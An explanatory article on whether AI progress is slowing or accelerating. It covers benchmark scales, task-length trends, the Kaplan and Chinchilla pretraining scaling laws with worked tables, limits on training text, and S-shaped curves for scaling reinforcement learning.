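# Is AI progress slowing or accelerating? Scaling returns, diminishing gains and the claim that systems are "good enough"

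## What it means for AI progress to slow down or speed up

Progress in artificial intelligence (AI) is growth in what AI systems can do. Researchers, investors and governments disagree about whether that growth is slowing down or speeding up. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), to which over 100 independent experts contributed, says progress could plausibly plateau, continue at recent rates or accelerate dramatically between now and 2030. Some of the disagreement is about facts, but much of it arises because people use the word "progress" for different quantities or measure the same quantity on different scales.

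### How developers build and test the models

The dispute is mostly about frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given date, whether or not the public can use them. They are general-purpose, so one model can write software, summarise a contract and solve a physics problem. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

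An AI model is a very large network of adjustable numbers. In pretraining, the first stage of training, the model repeatedly predicts the next piece of text (or other data), and an automatic procedure adjusts the numbers to reduce its errors. Everything after that is called post-training. The part that matters most here is reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts a task many times, a checker scores the attempts, and the procedure adjusts the network to make attempts like the better ones more likely. Scoring is easiest for tasks that researchers call verifiable, where a computer can check the result, such as writing a program that must pass tests or computing a sum with a known answer.

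Heavy use of RL produced reasoning models, which generate intermediate steps, sometimes pages of them, before answering. The first, OpenAI's o1, appeared in 2024.

Building a model and running it both take computation, or "compute". Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train the model. The largest training runs probably passed 10^26 operations in 2025, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*. Inference compute is what the finished model uses each time it answers, and a reasoning model can use a great deal of it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that, since January 2025, improvements have come increasingly from post-training and inference compute and less from larger models. Someone who tracked only model size could have concluded that progress was stalling in a year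 when performance in mathematics and programming rose sharply.

Researchers compare models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring them. Once the best models all get nearly everything right, a benchmark no longer separates them, and researchers call it saturated. Scores then level off because they are near the maximum, even though the models may still be improving.

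### Pace, returns and sufficiency

The question "Is AI progress slowing?" can be about pace, returns to scale or sufficiency. Pace is how much measured capability rises per year. Returns to scale are how much capability rises per added unit of compute, data or money. Sufficiency is whether buyers and developers think current systems are good enough and would stop paying for better ones.

People most often confuse pace with returns. In an invented example, a developer quadruples its compute every year, and each quadrupling adds 5 points to its best model's score.

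| Year | Units of compute | Score | Points gained that year | Points per added unit of compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100 | – | – |
| 1 | 4 | 105 | 5 | 1.67 |
| 2 | 16 | 110 | 5 | 0.42 |
| 3 | 64 | 115 | 5 | 0.10 |

Suppose each quadrupling of compute adds 5 points of capability, and a developer starts with one unit of compute and quadruples it every year. The return on each extra unit falls to a quarter of its former level every year, but capability still rises by 5 points a year because exponential growth in compute keeps up with the rising amount each point requires. The developer may not be able to keep paying for this growth, since it would need about a million units by year 10. If compute only doubled each year, the pace would halve to 2.5 points a year, even though the relation between compute and capability had not changed.

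Suppose that after year 3 the developer buys no more compute, but its researchers find methods that make each operation as useful as eight were before. The score rises by 7.5 points in the following year, more than in any earlier year. Researchers call this an improvement in algorithmic efficiency, and through it progress can speed up even when the compute budget stays flat.

Real returns diminish steeply too. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) works through a standard estimate in which a developer must multiply training compute by roughly 90 each time it halves a model's error rate. If the imaginary developer kept quadrupling its compute every year, each halving would take the same time, a little over three years.

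Progress also seems to have sped up recently at one company without faster growth in compute. METR, an outside research organisation, spent 11 weeks investigating Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). In passages quoted in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR estimates that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models have grown since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR is confident that faster scaling of training compute did not cause this. Compute may well have kept growing, as it does in the table, but the claim is that its growth did not speed up.

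Whether a model is good enough depends on what its users want as well as on what it can do. Fogelson and colleagues imagine two software engineers who use AI to write code. One has to check the output every few hours anyway and wants it to be right within that interval. As accuracy nears 100%, further improvements matter less and less to her. The other wants to hand over the longest task the model can manage, so there is no obvious point at which better models would stop being useful to him. Chess programs are already good enough for most people. Any budget smartphone can now beat a world champion, so someone who only wants an opponent stronger than every human doesn't benefit as the programs continue to improve.

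Demand also affects the pace of progress. Fogelson and colleagues point out that compute can keep growing exponentially only if revenue grows fast enough to justify the spending. If most customers resembled the first engineer, the money would eventually run short, and progress would probably slow unless better methods made up for the slower growth in compute.

### Why capability has no natural unit

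Measuring either pace or returns requires a number for capability, and nobody has found a unit for it comparable to the kilogram for mass. The most common substitute is a percentage score on a benchmark. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) assumes that a score rises roughly in line with capability only in the middle of a benchmark's range. Models below that range all score about 0%, and models above it all score about 100%, however much their capabilities differ. The actual minimum and maximum can also vary, because blind guessing earns 25% on a four-option multiple-choice test and mistakes in the answer key can hold a perfect model below 100%. The resulting curve is S-shaped, so a model that improves steadily will seem to make no progress at first, then improve quickly, and then slow down.

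Scores in the middle of the range can also mislead, because they depend on which tasks the designers happened to include. *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* gives the example of FrontierMath, which it describes as 300 mathematics problems that are generally hard for humans. A sudden gain of 20 percentage points there means 60 more solved problems. The model may have become much better at mathematics, or it may have acquired one skill that 60 similar problems all needed, and the score alone cannot distinguish the two. The essay argues that benchmark scores can loosely rank models but cannot measure how far apart they are, which seems right for most single benchmarks.

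Changing the scale can also change the shape of a trend, even when the data stay the same. Chess programs have improved roughly in a straight line when measured in Elo points, the usual rating for players. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) explains that an Elo rating is the logarithm of a more basic measure of strength, which gives the odds that one player beats another. (A lead of 400 points multiplies the odds by ten.) So the same programs have improved exponentially in their odds of beating a fixed opponent. Ord adds that returns can be increasing on one reasonable scale and diminishing on another. Similarly, if the scores in the first table were logarithms of some underlying strength, with a suitable base, each added unit of compute would add the same amount of strength.

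The effect is clearest in task length, the measure behind some of the best-known charts of AI progress. Task length is measured in minutes of skilled human work. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the length of task a model succeeds at half the time quadruples every year.

| Year | Task length at 50% success (minutes) | Minutes gained that year | Doublings since year 0 | Success rate on one-hour tasks |
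|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | – | 0 | under 1% |
| 1 | 4 | 3 | 2 | under 1% |
| 2 | 16 | 12 | 4 | 7% |
| 3 | 64 | 48 | 6 | 52% |
| 4 | 256 | 192 | 8 | 85% |
| 5 | 1,024 | 768 | 10 | 96% |

On an ordinary chart 20 centimetres tall, the point for year 2 is three millimetres from the bottom, year 4 is at five centimetres, and year 5 is at the top, so growth looks explosive. On a logarithmic axis, where equal distances stand for equal multiples, the same points form a straight line that climbs four centimetres a year. The last column assumes that the model is equally likely to fail in every minute of a task, so its success rate on an hour's work is 0.5 raised to the power 60/*h*, where *h* is the task length in the second column. This is a version of a simple model that Fogelson and colleagues discuss, in which a long task is a chain of steps that must all succeed. Someone who plotted only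 that column would see almost no change for two years, then gains of 45, 33 and 11 points in years 3, 4 and 5, and might well conclude that progress was slowing.

None of the three curves is the true one. If minutes measured capability directly, the final year would have brought three times as much progress as the whole previous history of the field, which is hard to believe. The percentages make that year look minor, but the failure rate fell from 15% to 4%, which would matter to a business that has to deal with each failure. Changing the scale doesn't affect which model is better than another, when a system first managed a given task, or what it cost to get there.

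The advantage of task length is that it is tied to an external scale, human working time, which makes the numbers easier to interpret. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) identifies this as the key idea of the measure, in contrast to the arbitrary units of difficulty that a statistical model derives from AI test results. Task length is still not a measure of general intelligence. Ord observes that even an infinite task length would mean only perfect reliability on the kinds of task in the test. Such a system might still be poor at learning from few examples or at creative work.

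Researchers must choose a scale before they can test whether AI progress has accelerated. *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, uses the logarithm of task length, so exponential growth counts as steady progress and only an upward bend in the line counts as acceleration. Epoch fitted eight curves to the earlier data, from a straight line to one that reaches infinity at a finite date, and compared how well each predicted the performance of later models. It found strong evidence of a speed-up on three of four measures, with reasoning models improving two to three times as fast as other models. Those three measures focus heavily on programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to verify, and Epoch warns that the speed-up may not extend to other work.

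On a logarithmic axis, growth with a constant doubling time is a straight line, and a shorter doubling time makes the line steeper. *METR time horizons now 10x/year* converts a doubling every 7 months into growth of about 3.3 times a year, and puts the more recent rate at about 10 times a year, which is a doubling about every three and a half months.

Even if researchers agreed on a scale for measuring progress, they could still disagree about its future. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) uses the same kind of task-length data and attributes the growth to two technologies, the base model and the reasoning that developers later added to it. New technologies tend to improve fastest just after their introduction. On this reading, the recent exponential growth came largely from the introduction of reasoning and will end unless further breakthroughs follow.

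### Why the kinds of evidence can disagree

Controlled training runs, and the theory based on them, show how far a model's prediction error falls with more compute or data when nothing else changes. Benchmarks, and the indices that combine many of them, measure performance on fixed sets of tasks, mostly ones a computer can mark. Even two indices can diverge because they contain different tasks. Todd's best guess about one such gap, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, is that Anthropic's index contains more coding and more "agentic" tasks, in which a model acts over many steps, while Epoch's depends more on mathematics at the upper end.

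Task-length studies measure how much skilled human work a model can complete in one go at a stated success rate. Field studies measure whether people who have AI tools get more done than people who lack them. The results can easily differ because performance on tests before release does not reliably predict how useful a system will be in practice, a problem the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls the evaluation gap.

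Cost data measure how much compute and money developers spend to reach a given level of capability. Data from inside AI companies measure how good the unreleased models are and how much of the company's own research they speed up. Whether progress appears to be accelerating can depend entirely on whether these internal models are counted. The commentator thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop better AI systems), argues that Anthropic's public models alone are compatible with a single jump and an otherwise unchanged rate, but that this reading fails once the internal models are included. Outsiders can only partly check such data. METR discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that the company said it did so to withhold information that could accelerate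 other developers.

Forecasts measure what experts or crowds believe will happen, on whatever scale the forecasters had in mind. Market behaviour measures what customers will pay for at current prices, so it is far better evidence of whether systems are good enough than of how fast they are improving. Sales can boom while models aren't improving if people are only now finding uses for them. What developers do, such as how much they spend on safety testing or which releases they delay, measures how much further quality is worth to the companies, which may be less than it is worth to everyone else.

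## Scaling laws for pretraining, and why returns always diminish

Returns to scale are easiest to measure in pretraining, because researchers can train many models by the same method and vary only their size and the amount of text. They fit a curve to the results and use it to estimate how good a bigger model would be before paying to train it. Researchers call this curve a scaling law, though it is only a regularity in the data and could fail at sizes nobody has tried.

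The vertical axis shows loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text. A model reads text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and at each point it gives every possible next token a probability. Loss is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. At a loss of 1.94, the model is, on average, as uncertain as someone choosing among seven equally likely tokens. At 1.75, the number of tokens falls to a little under six.

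### The experiments behind the curves

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, found that loss falls as a power law in model size, data and compute, with some trends holding over more than seven orders of magnitude. In a power law, multiplying the input by a fixed factor multiplies the output by another fixed factor. They advised developers to train very large models on fairly little text. A developer with ten times the compute would make the model 5.5 times bigger but use only 1.8 times as many tokens. Developers largely followed this advice, and most of the biggest models of the next two years were trained on about 300 billion tokens each, whatever their size.

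Two years later, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) reached a different answer in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. They trained over 400 models, with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network), on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. In one experiment, they trained models of many sizes at each of nine fixed compute budgets. On a given budget, a smaller model can be trained on more text, so as size increases, loss falls and then rises. The best size for that budget is where loss is lowest. As the budgets grew, the best size and the best amount of text rose at about the same rate. With ten times the compute, each should grow roughly threefold.

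They tested this on one large model, Chinchilla, which was trained with the same compute as DeepMind's earlier Gopher but had a quarter of the parameters (70 billion) and about four times the training text (1.4 trillion tokens). Chinchilla scored 67.6% on MMLU, a set of exam-style questions in 57 subjects, compared with 60.0% for Gopher.

Kaplan's advice was wrong for fairly mundane reasons. Training changes a network in steps that shrink on a schedule, and Kaplan and colleagues used the same schedule for every run. Loss is higher partway through a long schedule than at the end of a shorter one, which skewed the comparison towards large models. Most of their models were also very small, and *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) cites later work that traced part of the discrepancy to how Kaplan and colleagues counted parameters.

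Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter became a rule of thumb, but *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that it is optimal only for minimising loss on a fixed training budget. A company that expects heavy use of its model also has to pay to run it, so it may prefer a smaller model trained on far more text.

### The formula, worked through

Hoffmann and colleagues summarised their runs in one formula:

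loss = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

*N* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of training tokens. *E* is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because text is partly unpredictable. A/N^a is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and B/D^b is the extra loss from training on a limited amount of text. *A* and *B* scale these two losses, and the exponents *a* and *b* set how quickly they shrink as *N* and *D* grow. The published values are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28.

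The first row of the table is Chinchilla, and each of the next two rows has 10 times as many parameters (N) and tokens (D) as the row above. Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D operations, so it increases 100-fold with each row.

| Parameters | Tokens | Training compute (FLOP) | Size penalty | Data penalty | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 5.9 × 10^23 | 0.083 | 0.163 | 1.94 |
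| 700 billion | 14 trillion | 5.9 × 10^25 | 0.038 | 0.086 | 1.81 |
| 7 trillion | 140 trillion | 5.9 × 10^27 | 0.017 | 0.045 | 1.75 |

The constants need some correction. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered 240 of the original data points from a published chart and fitted the formula again. They found that the original fitting program had stopped too early, and a lead author of the Hoffmann paper confirmed this. Rounding the exponents had also made the fit worse. The original error margins were so narrow that they would have required about 600,000 training runs. The faulty fit implied about 70 tokens per parameter. The new fit gives about 20, which matches what Hoffmann and colleagues had found by other methods and used for Chinchilla.

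The corrected values are E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, B = 2085.43, a = 0.3478 and b = 0.3658. These change the losses in the table to 1.97, 1.89 and 1.85. The floor is higher and the penalties shrink somewhat faster, but the pattern is the same.

The formula's general advice is more reliable than its exact predictions. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* finds that the advice to scale size and data together holds under a range of changes to the analysis. But *(Mis)Fitting* (2025), a survey of over 50 papers on scaling laws, finds that choices about training and curve fitting can lead to significantly different conclusions, and that many papers leave out details needed to check their conclusions. *Skaling* (2026) proposes a different formula that mostly extrapolates better than Hoffmann's. The bottom row of the table also depends on the curve holding at 10,000 times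 Chinchilla's compute, but Hoffmann and colleagues had only two comparable large runs and saw signs of curvature at the top of their range.

### What "diminishing returns" means

Returns diminish when each added unit of compute lowers loss by less than the previous one. In the table, the first hundredfold increase in compute lowers loss by 0.12 and the second lowers it by 0.06. The second increase also takes 100 times as many operations, so each added operation lowers loss by about 1/200 as much on average.

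Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, use a version of the law that depends only on compute, *C*, and assumes that the developer divides it well between size and data:

loss = 1.7 + 1070/C^0.155

Under this formula, when a developer uses ten times as much compute, each additional operation reduces the loss by about a fourteenth as much. Halving the part of the loss above the floor takes about 87 times the compute, close to the factor of 90 that Fogelson and colleagues use for halving a model's error rate. These ratios are the same at any starting amount of compute, so returns were diminishing in the same way when the models were tiny.

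Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* points out that the well-known graphs in the 2020 paper make steeply diminishing returns look like steady improvement because both axes are logarithmic.

Diminishing returns don't by themselves show that scaling has stopped working. The independent writer Gwern argues in *Scaling 'Diminishing Returns'* that the phrase is news only if it means results worse than the known power laws would give. He made the case at more length in the reader comments under Econlib's *the importance of diminishing returns* in November 2024, amid press reports that new models had disappointed their developers. The economist Scott Sumner had argued there that someone who read 100 good economics textbooks wouldn't know even twice as much as someone who read 10. Gwern agreed that returns to data diminish, but replied that AI researchers had measured this in detail and designed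 their models around it.

Gwern also listed several possible reasons for a report that a new model was disappointing. Training might have broken down, or the model might predict text less well than the curve implied. The developer might have used only 10 times the compute of the previous model, when earlier generations had used about 100 times. Loss might have fallen as predicted while benchmark scores stagnated, or the scores might have risen without users finding the model more useful. Too small an increase in compute would not mean the scaling law had failed, and if loss fell as predicted, the problem would be in how lower loss translates into usefulness.

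Hoffmann's formula predicts that loss falls by only about 6% when compute rises a hundredfold from Chinchilla's level. A small gain from a huge increase in compute is therefore roughly what one should expect if the law still holds, at least for loss. Shukla (2025), in *The AI Scaling Wall of Diminishing Returns*, writes that language models are hitting a wall because compute grows 10 to 100 times "while accuracy barely moves". To show that there is a wall, a critic would have to show that a particular training run did worse than the formula predicted.

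Rushing and Gomez-Lavin (2024), in *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?*, think that the hypothesis can be tested for error rates, because the power law gives exact numbers. They argue that the stronger claim, that new abilities emerge as error falls, can't be tested this way, because nobody specifies in advance which abilities will appear, or when.

### From small gains in accuracy to longer tasks

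Nobody buys a model for its loss. A small fall in loss might matter very little to users or a great deal, and one argument that it could matter a great deal comes from long tasks. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, use the simple model that Fogelson and colleagues also discuss, in which every step of a long task must succeed. If a model gets each step right with probability *p*, its chance of completing *t* steps is p^t. Setting that chance equal to a chosen success rate *s* and solving for the number of steps gives

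H = ln(s)/ln(p)

where *H* is the length of task that the model completes at that success rate. For s = 0.5, a model that is right 90% of the time per step manages about 7 steps. At 99% it manages 69, and at 99.9% it manages 693. Measured on single steps, the second gain is only a tenth as big as the first, but each makes the task about ten times longer.

The formula doesn't include the compute needed for the extra accuracy, which, judging by the scaling law, is probably large. If the error rate per step falls in proportion to the loss above the floor, which is a rough guess, a developer needs about 87 times the compute to halve the error rate. Halving it only doubles the length of task a system can complete, so returns to compute also diminish when measured by task length.

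Gundlach and colleagues assume that the training compute of the largest models grows fivefold a year and that better methods make each operation 2.8 times as effective each year. Effective compute would then grow 14-fold a year and, by the guess above, task length would double about every 20 months. Sinha and colleagues cite METR's measurement of a doubling every 7 months. So either the error rate per step fell much faster than the loss did, or something besides larger pretraining runs caused much of the improvement. Reinforcement learning and longer reasoning are the obvious candidates.

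Sinha and colleagues also ran experiments in which the models needed neither knowledge nor planning. They gave each model a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. Each turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. They tested four sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3 and three of Google's Gemma3, at first without letting them write out intermediate steps.

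All but the smallest model in each family were almost perfect on the first turn. Yet within 15 turns, even the best model, Qwen3 with 32 billion parameters, was getting the total right less than half the time. Larger models stayed accurate for many more turns than smaller ones, and the benefit of added size didn't appear to shrink as models grew. This is suggestive, but the researchers didn't fit a scaling law because they had at most four model sizes per family.

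The formula assumes constant accuracy, but the result implies that the models' accuracy fell as the task went on. At a constant 99% per turn, a model would have about a 50% chance of lasting 69 turns. A model with constant accuracy would fail half the time by turn 15 only if that accuracy were about 95.5% or less, far below what the models achieved on the first turn.

To find out why, the researchers edited the record of earlier turns to contain a chosen share of wrong answers. Accuracy at turn 100 was somewhat lower than at the start even when the record had no mistakes, so length alone did some harm. But the more wrong answers they planted, the more mistakes the models made, an effect they call self-conditioning. Models with more than 200 billion parameters had almost no trouble with length up to 100 turns, but planted mistakes still made them worse. A likely explanation is that pretraining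 teaches a model to continue text in the same pattern, so a record full of mistakes makes another mistake more likely.

So errors are not independent, because one makes the next more likely. A model of this kind will finish shorter tasks than its accuracy on single steps would suggest. But a model that notices and corrects a mistake can complete a task that the formula counts as failed. Qwen3 models trained by RL to reason before answering showed no self-conditioning, even when every earlier answer in the record was wrong.

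Reasoning also let models take many more steps within a single turn. Without written reasoning, even very large models could not add more than about six numbers at once. With it, the leading models of mid-2025 completed very different numbers of steps at 80% accuracy: 2,176 for GPT-5, 432 for Claude 4 Sonnet and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Sinha and colleagues describe success on their task as necessary but not sufficient for long real-world work, where a model has to choose its own steps and there may be several good plans.

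### Whether spending more still buys an advantage

Gundlach and colleagues draw almost the opposite conclusion from the same diminishing returns. They compare a leading developer, whose spending on compute grows 3.6-fold a year, with a "meek" one that always spends $1,000 per model. Each year, cheaper hardware gives both developers 1.4 times as much compute per dollar, and better methods make that compute 2.8 times as effective. The leader pulls ahead at first, but eventually both approach the loss floor of 1.7 and the gap between them closes.

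With these figures, the gap peaks at about 0.20 after a little over three years, when the leader is spending 70 times as much. After ten years the gap has shrunk to 0.09, even though the leader is spending about 340,000 times as much, or roughly $340 million per model.

Whether a gap of 0.09 is small depends on how the models are used. After those ten years, the meek model's loss is about 0.10 above the floor and the leader's is about 0.014, so the meek model has about seven times as much avoidable loss, and that ratio keeps growing. If errors per step are proportional to avoidable loss, the leader's model can complete tasks about seven times as long. The two papers therefore disagree less about scaling than about what makes a model valuable. If customers care about the quality of single answers, cheap models catch up, but if they want long tasks done without mistakes, the leader's advantage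 can keep growing even as the gap in loss disappears.

Gundlach and colleagues partly recognise this. When they model tasks in which several exam questions must all be answered correctly, the leader's advantage lasts longer. They also note that small differences in loss may decide contests between adversaries. RL and synthetic data (text produced by models), they add, could invalidate their model, which assumes that everyone learns from the same fixed body of human text.

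Their real-world evidence is mixed. Among models priced at $0.50 to $1 per million tokens, the best had come much closer to the top score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, but scores on any benchmark converge as it saturates. When they compared models by number of parameters, a rough stand-in for training compute, the gap seemed constant or growing. They call the data inconclusive.

Sara Hooker, who formerly led the research group Cohere Labs, makes a broader case against scaling. She asked whether bigger is always better in a 2024 essay, *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*. In *On the Slow Death of Scaling*, she argues that the relation between training compute and performance is uncertain and changing quickly. Her main evidence is that small models now beat much larger ones. Dubach recounts two of her examples in *The Most Expensive Assumption in AI*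 (2026): Llama-3 with 8 billion parameters outperforms Falcon with 180 billion, and Aya 23 with 8 billion outperforms BLOOM with 176 billion. Dubach also reports that Hooker plotted two years of submissions to a public leaderboard and found that small models were systematically beating larger ones.

These examples show that the number of parameters is a poor guide to quality, but they are weaker evidence against scaling laws. Hoffmann's formula itself predicts that a model with 8 billion parameters trained on about 2.6 trillion tokens would match the loss of one with 175 billion parameters trained on 300 billion tokens, as OpenAI's GPT-3 was, with about 40% of the compute. Comparing models from different years also mixes the effect of size with the effects of better data and methods.

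The same formula implies that a small model's loss has a minimum, however much text it is trained on. With 8 billion parameters, that minimum is about 1.86, while the 700-billion-parameter model in the table reaches 1.81. Better methods can lower the minimum, but they would normally help the larger model too.

Hooker's other, stronger objection is that scaling laws reliably predict only pretraining loss, not how well a model will do at actual tasks. Sinha's experiments offer some support for this, since models that were almost equally good at a single addition differed greatly over many additions. Someone deciding whether to pay for a training run needs an estimate of task performance as well as the loss predicted by the scaling law.

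### The supply of human-written text

Balanced scaling also needs enormous amounts of text. By one estimate from Hoffmann and colleagues, a model with a trillion parameters should be trained on 21 trillion tokens, and one with 10 trillion parameters on 216 trillion. Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2022) estimate in *Will we run out of data?* that, if trends continue, training datasets will be about as large as the whole stock of public human-written text sometime between 2026 and 2032. The date comes slightly earlier if developers train small models on more text than the 20-to-1 rule suggests, which they have good commercial reasons to do.

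Gwern doubts that text was as scarce as people claimed in the early 2020s. In comments at Econlib, he noted that Common Crawl, the collection of web pages that many developers relied on, left out all of Twitter. Developers reported training on a few million books, while Google Books held perhaps a few hundred million books' worth of text. They could also license newspaper archives, pay graduate students to write, or filter their existing text more carefully. Much of this lies outside the public stock that Villalobos and colleagues count, so the free text may still run out when they predict, and developers may then have to pay for more.

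Hoffmann's formula shows roughly how a hard limit on text would affect loss. Suppose a developer has trained the 700-billion-parameter model on 14 trillion tokens and can find no more text. Using ten times the compute to train a larger model on the same text would lower loss by only 0.02, from 1.81 to 1.79, instead of the 0.04 expected if text were plentiful. Loss would never fall below about 1.78, however large the model became. Gwern says a wall would have to mean this kind of shortfall relative to balanced scaling.

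Villalobos and colleagues suggest that developers could get around the limit by using synthetic data, training models on fields where data is plentiful, or making models learn more from each token. Developers could also train on the same text several times. The runs behind Hoffmann's formula used less than one pass through the data, so developers can't use the formula to predict how much a second pass would improve a model.

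## Scaling reinforcement learning and inference compute

A shortage of text matters much less for the compute that developers use after pretraining. *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, quotes Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, as saying that companies mainly scaled pretraining from 2020 to 2023 and that RL for reasoning became a new focus in 2024.

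### Where the compute goes

*The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) describes a fairly standard RL set-up for large language models. At each training step, the model attempts 48 mathematics problems 16 times each, writing up to 12,288 tokens of reasoning before each solution. A program gives each attempt +1 for a right final answer and −1 for a wrong one, and training then favours the attempts that beat the average for their problem. In a typical run, 64 chips generated attempts and 16 adjusted the network.

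If all 16 attempts at a problem get the same score, none beats the average and the model learns nothing from that problem. This happens 85% of the time when the model has a 1% chance of solving the problem, because every attempt fails, and just as often when it has a 99% chance, because every attempt succeeds. At 50%, the attempts almost never all get the same score. So a model learns most from RL on problems it sometimes solves.

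After training, a model can use more compute by reasoning for longer, which lets it split a problem into steps it can do reliably. It can also make many attempts in parallel, and a person or program then chooses one. If each attempt has a 10% chance of success, 16 attempts have an 81% chance of including a right answer, and 32 have a 97% chance. But the person or program still has to find the right answer among the wrong ones. Software tests can often do this for code. For a business plan, the user would have to rely on something weaker, such as another model's opinion.

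### A curve with a ceiling

Khatri and colleagues used more than 400,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one AI chip) to find out how performance rises with RL compute. They trained mostly a model with 8 billion parameters, and tested it on 1,000 problems that they had kept out of training. Instead of the power law that researchers use for pretraining, they fitted an S-shaped curve:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀)/(1 + (M/C)^B)

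Here *R* is the share of attempts that succeed after the developer has spent *C* units of RL compute, *R*₀ is the starting share and *A* is the ceiling. *M* is the compute at which the model has made half of its eventual gain, and *B* sets how steep the curve is. With B = 2, close to their estimate for their best recipe, the formula gives these figures:

| RL compute, as a multiple of M | Share of the eventual gain | Added by the last doubling (percentage points) |
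|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 6% | – |
| 1/2 | 20% | 14 |
| 1 | 50% | 30 |
| 2 | 80% | 30 |
| 4 | 94% | 14 |
| 8 | 98% | 4 |

A developer who had reached twice *M* would have seen two equal gains in a row, with little warning that the next would be half as big.

The choice of curve made a big difference to the forecast for the longest run, of 100,000 GPU-hours. A power law fitted to the first half of the run implied that the model would eventually get every problem right. Leaving out more of the early data lowered the predicted ceiling to 74%. The S-curve gave 64.5% both times, and the real run levelled off near 65%.

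If this estimate is right, about 35% of attempts would fail however long the developer kept training, but the ceiling applies only to one model, one set of problems and one recipe. In an earlier experiment, more precise arithmetic in the network's last layer raised the estimated ceiling from 52% to 61%. Longer reasoning also raised it. A much larger model, Meta's Llama 4 Scout, had a far higher ceiling and surpassed the small model's performance with a sixth of its RL compute. According to *A Primer in Post-Training Reasoning Data* (2026), the training data and the quality of the checker can also change the ceiling. A plateau in one run is therefore a reason to change the recipe or the model, but only weak evidence that RL in general can no longer improve models.

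Later work suggests the ceiling is harder to find in practice. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, fitted both an S-curve and a straight line (against the logarithm of compute) to two runs, then trained each model with nearly twice the compute. Both curves fitted the early data almost perfectly. The model trained only on mathematics then stayed closer to the straight line, while the one trained on mathematics and code levelled off as the S-curve predicted. Cheng and colleagues also note that Meta reported straight-line gains for its Muse Spark model. However, the middle of an S-curve also looks like a straight line on such a chart.

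Pretraining affects what RL can achieve. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained small language models on human chess games and then used RL on chess puzzles. Models with more pretraining started RL from a higher level and improved faster for each tenfold increase in RL compute. The same pattern appeared in a mathematics model with a billion parameters. For a given chess model, the best division of compute between pretraining and RL shifted towards RL as the budget grew, with RL's share rising from 5% to 32% in one case. These results suggest that pretraining and RL complement each other, at least at this small scale.

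Not every RL problem gives a smooth curve. In *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026) studied agents in two video games, without language models. Game scores were hard to predict, but each tenfold increase in compute raised Elo ratings by about 240 points in one game and 220 in the other, roughly quadrupling the odds of beating a fixed opponent. In one game, though, the best model size sometimes fell as compute grew, and Zheng and colleagues argue against expecting scaling laws for arbitrary environments.

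### Checkable tasks and transfer to other work

RL works best on tasks with answers that can be checked automatically, because every attempt needs a score and a large run involves millions of attempts. Paying lawyers to grade millions of contracts, for example, would be prohibitively expensive. Developers can use another model as the judge, but training will then also reward bad answers that the judge mistakenly scores highly. Parallel attempts also need scores, so both methods should improve mathematics and programming first.

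Whether those improvements carry over to other work is much less clear. Cheng and colleagues trained a Qwen3 model with 14 billion parameters and a Gemma 3 model with 12 billion on the same 48,000 mathematics problems. Both got better at mathematics, but on many other tasks one model improved while the other got worse. Adding 5,000 programming problems to Qwen3's training improved its programming but did not consistently help on other tasks.

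Researchers also dispute whether RL teaches models anything new or makes them more likely to use what they already know. One test is to compare success on a single attempt with the chance of at least one success in 1,024 attempts. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, RL most often raised single-attempt success but lowered success within 1,024 attempts, especially in mathematics. The trained model was more dependable, but it failed on some problems that the original model could solve given enough attempts. One exception was BoxNet, a task the original Qwen3 rarely solved, where RL raised single-attempt success from 3.8% to 9.9% and success within 1,024 attempts from 34% to 51%.

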